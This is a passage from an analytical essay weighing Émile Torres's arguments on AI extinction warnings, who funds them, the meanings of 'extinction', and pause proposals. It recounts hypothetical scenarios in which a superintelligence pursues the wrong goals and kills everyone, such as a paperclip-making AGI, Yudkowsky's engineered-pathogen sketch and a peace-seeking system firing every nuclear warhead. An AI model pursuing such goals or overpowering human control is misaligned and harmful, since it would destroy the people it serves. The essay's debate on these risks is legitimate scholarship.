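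The essay also groups together people who did different things. Altman and Dario Amodei founded labs and signed the extinction statement, but not the pause letter. Yudkowsky wants the big data centres shut down and doesn't run a lab. He contributed to the race mostly by writing about AGI, which made other people want to build it. In 2001 his mailing list advertised "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", but he became more worried soon afterwards, and it would be strange to hold that change of mind against him. He still went on to help found the summit. Of the people Torres names, only Tallinn and Musk both financed labs and asked for a pause.

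It is unclear whether a six-month pause would have served even Tallinn's interests. It would have kept Anthropic from training anything stronger than GPT-4, which is bad for an investor, but it would also have given Anthropic and OpenAI's other rivals time to catch up.

### Can a warning be true if its backers are compromised?

Even if Torres is right about every one of these ties, it would be a mistake to conclude from them that AI can't kill us. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of its source without looking at the reasons for it. Torres mostly avoids it. In the 2023 essay, Torres advises people to read such statements "with caution", and the 2024 essay is about who deserves a hearing. But a reader who learns from the 90% figure that one movement paid for a warning will easily conclude that the warning is propaganda.

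The money does explain why the warnings got so much attention. An organisation with $17 million can pay people to collect signatures and talk to journalists, and the data workers in Kenya had nothing comparable. A long list of famous names is therefore poor evidence that extinction matters more than those workers' treatment. It is also very weak evidence for or against the possibility of extinction.

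The objection has a limit, though, because the extinction statement contains no argument to examine. It relies on the authority of the people who signed it, so it is fair to ask what they stand to gain. We should give less weight to the word of a signatory whose salary comes from Open Philanthropy than to that of one who doesn't need the money.

This is why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are so important to the argument. They were already among the most honoured researchers in the field, and Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Torres answers that people can spread an idea without belonging to the group it came from. In Torres's view, TESCREALists such as Bostrom developed and popularised the fear of extinction, and their worldview is the "primary impetus" behind such statements even when outsiders sign them. Torres had also described how hard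 longtermists worked to win over researchers like Hinton and Bengio.

Gebru's account is more about money. In the Truthdig conversation, she recalled that people with these views used to be on the fringe of AI and many in the field laughed at them, so she could avoid them. She said they had come to the forefront of the funding over the previous few years, and that Anthropic alone had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism.

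Gebru's explanation may well be right about a young researcher who needs a grant, but it doesn't work for Hinton, who didn't need one. Torres's explanation is better, but it partly helps the case for the warnings. If it took a long struggle to convince Hinton and Bengio, they weren't credulous, and an expert who resists an argument for years before accepting it is more credible than one who believed it from the start.

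### Brennan's objection to the label

Ozy Brennan's essay in Asterisk criticizes the word TESCREAL itself, though Brennan thinks it has some use. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Yet both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting.

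Brennan argues that Torres takes the assumptions behind a conversation and assigns them to everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist can be afraid of AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres has since denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the letters in the acronym is a TESCREAList, and has said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals don't count. This clarification is sensible, but it also means that Torres can't rely on a donor's effective altruism alone to show that the donor is a TESCREAList.

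Brennan says the real disagreement is about facts. People who believe AI might drive us extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. That is true if the danger is large and near, but philosophy matters a great deal if the danger is small, because longtermists count so many future people that even a tiny risk is worth a huge effort to remove. Brennan replies that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance, and that worried people generally expect advanced AI well before 2100. Gebru remembers hearing the tiny-chance argument more than ten years earlier, from someone who had been at an effective altruism conference. The argument clearly existed, but one conversation doesn't show how many donors it persuaded.

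Towards the end, Brennan claims that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres did write that the solution was "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need intensive care. That is a good question for Torres, but it has no bearing on who paid for CAIS or whether Tallinn should advise governments. Brennan comes close here to dismissing an argument because of the person making it.

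### Whom should governments consult?

Torres's argument is stronger when the question is who should have influence. Officials can't check every forecast themselves, so they have to choose advisers, and they are entitled to ask who pays those advisers and how the advisers' earlier plans turned out. Open Philanthropy's influence went well beyond public statements. It paid for technology fellows in key Senate offices through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

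Brennan would call this ordinary. Brennan lists fundraising, coaching people to talk to journalists and taking part in government among the things that Torres objects to and that all social movements do. That is a fair defence against the charge of conspiracy, but it gives no reason to let the movement choose the advisers.

These people have a mixed track record. They correctly predicted that AGI would become a serious project, at a time when most of the field thought the idea was silly. But some of them thought that careful people could make AGI safe by building it first, and by their own account the result is a race that could kill everyone. A government could reasonably take their forecasts seriously and be much more sceptical of their strategies.

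Any rule about money also has to apply to the other side. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new political fund, meant partly to counter the case that Hinton and others make for regulation. Campaigners for the industry now use the funding argument too. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post story about a report from the Bull Moose Project. The report claims that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, and the story presents this as doomers "spending a fortune". Pixel Envy calls the story deceptive. By the report's own numbers, only $611 million, about a tenth of that sum, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.

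Torres and these campaigners point to the same donors, although Torres wants to stop the race and the campaigners want to win it. Shutting out everyone who helped to start the race would also exclude Hinton and Bengio, whose research made it possible. It would be more practical to let someone like Tallinn declare his investments and give evidence, but keep him off any body that decides what Anthropic may build.

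## Does Torres deny that AI could cause human extinction?

Torres's June 2023 essay for Salon is mostly about the word "extinction", which Torres thinks means something quite different to many of the people behind the extinction statement than it does to ordinary readers. Torres mentions CAIS's funding only in passing there and doesn't estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone. Torres took up that question nineteen days later in Truthdig, and their view has changed more than once.

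### Three kinds of extinction

Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction requires only that Homo sapiens die out, while final extinction also requires that we leave no successors. In normative extinction, we leave successors, but they lack something they ought to have. Many TESCREALists would say this missing thing is consciousness, because they think a world in which nobody feels anything contains nothing of value.

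In one of Torres's two cases, people alter their genes so heavily that within a generation or two a new species appears, whose members don't age and can connect their brains to the internet. The remaining ordinary humans eventually die out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the posthumans succeed us. It isn't normative extinction either, as long as the posthumans have whatever our successors ought to have.

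In the other case, someone tells an AGI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use. Homo sapiens disappears here too, but this isn't final extinction, because the AGI is our successor (Torres calls it "a technological case of parricide"). It is normative extinction, though, because a machine that only makes paperclips has none of the things people value in a civilisation.

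| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posthumans replace us and flourish | Yes | No | No |
| A paperclip-making AGI kills us | Yes | No | Yes |
| A disaster kills everyone and nothing succeeds us | Yes | Yes | No |

An ordinary reader would call all of these outcomes human extinction. Torres argues that a TESCREAList would mourn the paperclip world and the empty world but welcome the posthuman one, and so doesn't ultimately care whether our species survives.

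Torres has some good quotations to support this. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Torres also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who cheerfully expected machines to replace us, and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who wanted digital life to spread through the galaxy. Their views are poor evidence about the people who warn of extinction. Torres doesn't claim that either man signed the statement, and Page worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital future.

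A more relevant example is an October 2026 post by Musk, who had signed the pause letter. He wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) wrote that Musk now seems to share Page's view, although he had ended their friendship over it about ten years earlier. The post doesn't suggest that Musk is strongly committed to Homo sapiens, though a single post is weak evidence of what he wants.

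### Did the signatories mean something else?

Most signatories of the CAIS statement probably meant "extinction" in the ordinary sense. CAIS wrote the statement for the public and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which kill people and don't produce posthumans. Even a signatory who privately meant something else was asking governments to prevent extinction as readers would understand it.

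People can worry about extinction without caring about posthumans. Until recently the mathematician Timothy Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) pointed out that lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only the about 8.3 billion people alive now.

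People can also support the same policy for different reasons. An ordinary reader and a longtermist both want to prevent the paperclip disaster because everyone would die, though the longtermist might add that trillions of future people would never exist. By Torres's own account, many TESCREALists hope to upload their minds to computers within their lifetimes, so they have a strong personal interest in surviving until then.

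The different meanings start to matter once someone claims to have made superintelligence safe. Someone who wants Homo sapiens to continue could still object to building it, while someone who looks forward to posthumans would want to go ahead. Torres is right that the sentence hides this disagreement, but that doesn't show that the signatories are indifferent to people alive today.

Torres doesn't value the survival of the species for its own sake either. In their 2025 paper, Torres separates "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. They call themself an equivalence theorist, meaning they think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and premature deaths involved in dying out. On this view, our disappearance would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit, by contrast, thought Being Extinct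 was so bad that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

Torres therefore can't object to a posthuman future just because it would lack Homo sapiens. Their objection has to be that people would suffer, die early or lose their say in the matter. I think this is a stronger argument than the one in Salon, because even a transhumanist who feels no loyalty to the species has to answer it.

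### From alarm to doubt

Torres used to find the danger plausible. In *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2019) warned that if nobody worked out how to control AGI before it was built, "the default outcome could be total human annihilation". They called an AI arms race "profoundly foolish".

They were still worried in 2022, when they wrote about superintelligence for the Washington Post. Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, quotes their example of a system that is told to bring about world peace and launches every nuclear weapon, since there can be no war without people. (The headline goes too far. Tangermann's own summary is that Torres thought extinction was possible.)

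By 30 June 2023 Torres had changed their mind. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, they wrote that they had found the arguments "somewhat convincing" not long before, but now saw "no plausible account" of how an AGI could kill everyone. They still thought people should care about the possibility, since extinction would mean a terrible death for them and their families. But they doubted that the doomers had given a good reason to expect it.

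Torres went through the doomers' scenarios. Bostrom had imagined tiny factories around the world suddenly producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Yudkowsky had suggested a seemingly harmless virus that makes people suggestible, and then microscopic "diamondoid bacteria" that hide in everyone's blood and kill them at the same moment. Torres asked whether this made sense or was "utter madness", and demanded extraordinary evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

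Torres expected doomers to reply that a superintelligence could invent technology that looks like magic to us, as a smartphone would to a Neanderthal. Torres answered that once magic is allowed, any outcome is possible, including one where the machine magically spares us.

Another reply is to multiply a tiny chance of extinction by the enormous harm it would cause. Torres compared this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you give him $5. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but if a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability, you have to pay him.

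Torres's later remarks vary more. In January 2024, Case Western Reserve University reported that Torres had urged people not to panic over a survey in which AI researchers gave a 5% chance of extinction. The next month, Hastings-Woodhouse's *Émile P. Torres and I discuss where we agree and disagree* introduced Torres as an opponent of both the doomers and the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. In April, Torres wrote in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* that public fears of extinction from climate change and AI "are not irrational". But in the 2025 paper they were still "quite skeptical" of the doomers.

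### How good are Torres's reasons for doubt?

The comparison with Pascal's mugging works better against longtermists than against Gowers. The mugger can always name a bigger number, and longtermists can similarly appeal to 10^58 future people. But only about 8.3 billion people are alive now, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to about 8,300 expected deaths, which is serious but wouldn't outweigh every other problem.

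Many of the people warning of extinction also don't think the chance is tiny. Torres's 2025 paper cites Ord's estimate of about one in ten for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and Yudkowsky's of more than 95% for annihilation. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton suggesting 10% within twenty years, and later more than 50% for what he called "the existential threat". These estimates may be far too high, but warnings based on them don't depend on multiplying a negligible chance by an astronomical loss.

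So the important question is whether anyone can explain how AI would cause human extinction. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for Yudkowsky's institute, begin by arguing that AI won't stop at human ability and that a superintelligence will very probably pursue the wrong goals. They point out that in one year AI went from never winning a match of Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The Go example partly answers the complaint about magic, since a player can predict that a Go program will win without being able to predict its moves.

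But Go has fixed rules, whereas to cause extinction, as Torres says, a hostile superintelligence would have to reach even people in the Amazon, northern Siberia and Antarctica. Torres's scepticism is strongest against literal extinction, because superior intelligence is a better reason to expect that AI could overpower governments or kill billions than to expect that it could leave no survivors.

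Torres's own 2022 example, in which a machine seeking peace fires every nuclear warhead in the world, has the same problem. In the Truthdig essay, Torres cites a study that found about three billion people would survive a nuclear war between the US and Russia. Firing every warhead would be worse, but it might well not kill everyone either.

Engineered disease is a more worrying possibility, and an AI wouldn't need impossible powers to cause it. In 2025 Torres listed synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and "possibly" superintelligence as apparent sources of extinction risk. If people could use synthetic biology to cause our extinction, it is hard to see why an AI with the same skills and equipment couldn't. If no pathogen could kill everyone, synthetic biology wouldn't belong on the list either.

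Torres's complaints are also in some tension with each other. In 2023 they objected that the doomers had no plausible story. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, they dismissed a detailed forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues as mostly "sci-fi speculation", partly because each added detail makes a story less probable. They are right about the probability, but if they reject vague accounts as magic and detailed ones as too specific, the doomers can't give an acceptable answer. An objector can reasonably ask for one workable route to extinction, but the total risk also includes routes nobody has thought of.

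### Extinction as the result of success

In 2026 Torres began to stress a different danger. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) told journalists in November that if companies build a superintelligence "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview, "our biological species will almost certainly die out". An AI is usually called aligned if it reliably acts on human values or intentions, so Torres is predicting extinction even if safety researchers succeed. This is the posthuman case from the Salon essay, in which terminal extinction happens without the other two kinds.

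In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want machines to replace us outright from people who want to merge with machines or upload their own minds. Torres thinks most of the second group also want posthumans to take our place, and disagree with the first only about what kind of posthuman. Someone could welcome posthumans and still want ordinary humans to live alongside them, but Torres thinks this "coexistence view" is completely implausible. On Torres's account, posthumans would have no reason to keep us, because we would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted for something else.

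This is close to the paperclip argument. In both, a more powerful being wants what we have and sees no reason to leave us alone. Torres can point out that some transhumanists have published their ambitions, whereas the paperclip machine's goal is hypothetical. Those ambitions provide a motive for replacing humanity, but they don't explain how anyone would do it.

In the December post on AI welfare, Torres says extinction might happen all at once or gradually. One gradual route begins with AI companies persuading policymakers that their models have moral standing, which would give the companies an excuse to treat human needs as a lower priority. This is a recognisable political process, but extinction would require many further steps, and each could fail. Torres had earlier allowed in Salon that posthumans might keep us "in pens or as pets". The resource argument does not give enough support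 for the later "almost certainly".

The same prediction explains why Torres opposes superintelligence but won't endorse "AI safety". In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that the field's ultimate aims, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly pro-extinction. Torres starts from Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe as anything that prevents a posthuman utopia. On this definition, the alignment problem is how to build a superintelligence that doesn't prevent that utopia. Torres concludes that an "aligned" superintelligence is just one that brings it about.

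The last step doesn't work. A superintelligence used only to run hospitals would neither prevent nor create a posthuman future. Many alignment researchers just want machines to do what their users intend, regardless of what Bostrom meant in 2002. The words "as traditionally conceived" may exclude them, in which case Torres is describing the field's founders more than its current researchers.

Torres is right about some of the field's allies, however. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an open letter from that autumn by Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist writer. Alexander wants to give scientists time to solve alignment, but he thinks a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres and Alexander could both support slowing AI development now but disagree completely about whether to resume it.

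### What does Torres want?

Torres called for a pause before FLI did. In the 2022 Washington Post piece, they wrote that AI research "must slow down, or even pause", and that governments should make that decision if researchers wouldn't. The pause letter, published seven months later, gave governments the same role. Torres also says their support for a moratorium had helped put them at odds with FLI years before.

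Torres did not always think stopping was possible. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls reading a book by Ray Kurzweil around 2006 and wondering at first whether people should simply not develop such dangerous technologies. Kurzweil's argument that nothing could stop these technologies eventually convinced Torres, who later worked as his research assistant. They now reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. This matters because, if it were inevitable, the only sensible project would be to make it safe.

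It also explains why someone who wants to stop AI development might still reject the pause letter. FLI asked for a six-month pause to write safety rules, after which the labs could resume work towards more powerful systems, and it promised a flourishing future with AI. Someone who doesn't want superintelligence at all could see this as a safer way to build something they don't want built. Torres also objected to the people behind the letter and to its omission of existing harms.

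That position is consistent, but it has a drawback. A person who thinks the race is out of control might accept a short pause from people they distrust, because labs that have stopped once may be easier to stop again. But a pause run by those people could give them more authority over what happens next. Which of these matters more is a political question outside the scope of Torres's theory of extinction.

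The Future of Life Institute's next big call, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), was closer to Torres's position. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It sets no date for lifting the ban. Torres would presumably distrust the safety condition, since they think even an aligned superintelligence would end our species, but the public support condition fits their argument well.

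It is unclear whether Torres signed the statement or responded to it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, doesn't name Torres among the notable signatories, but the statement has 71,390 signatures, so their absence from a short list is very weak evidence that they didn't sign.

Hardin also reports an American poll in which 64% of people said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Torres makes a much stronger claim in the October post, that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. Torres is probably right that few people want this, but the poll question was about safety, and some of the 64% might accept superintelligence once they were satisfied that it was safe.

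In that post, Torres says they advocate nothing beyond "debate and persuasion". They are founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL ideas and hope to influence the young progressives who won seats in Congress in November 2026. If Congress ever votes on a halt, Torres will probably need the votes of people who, like Alexander, want to stop only until someone solves alignment.
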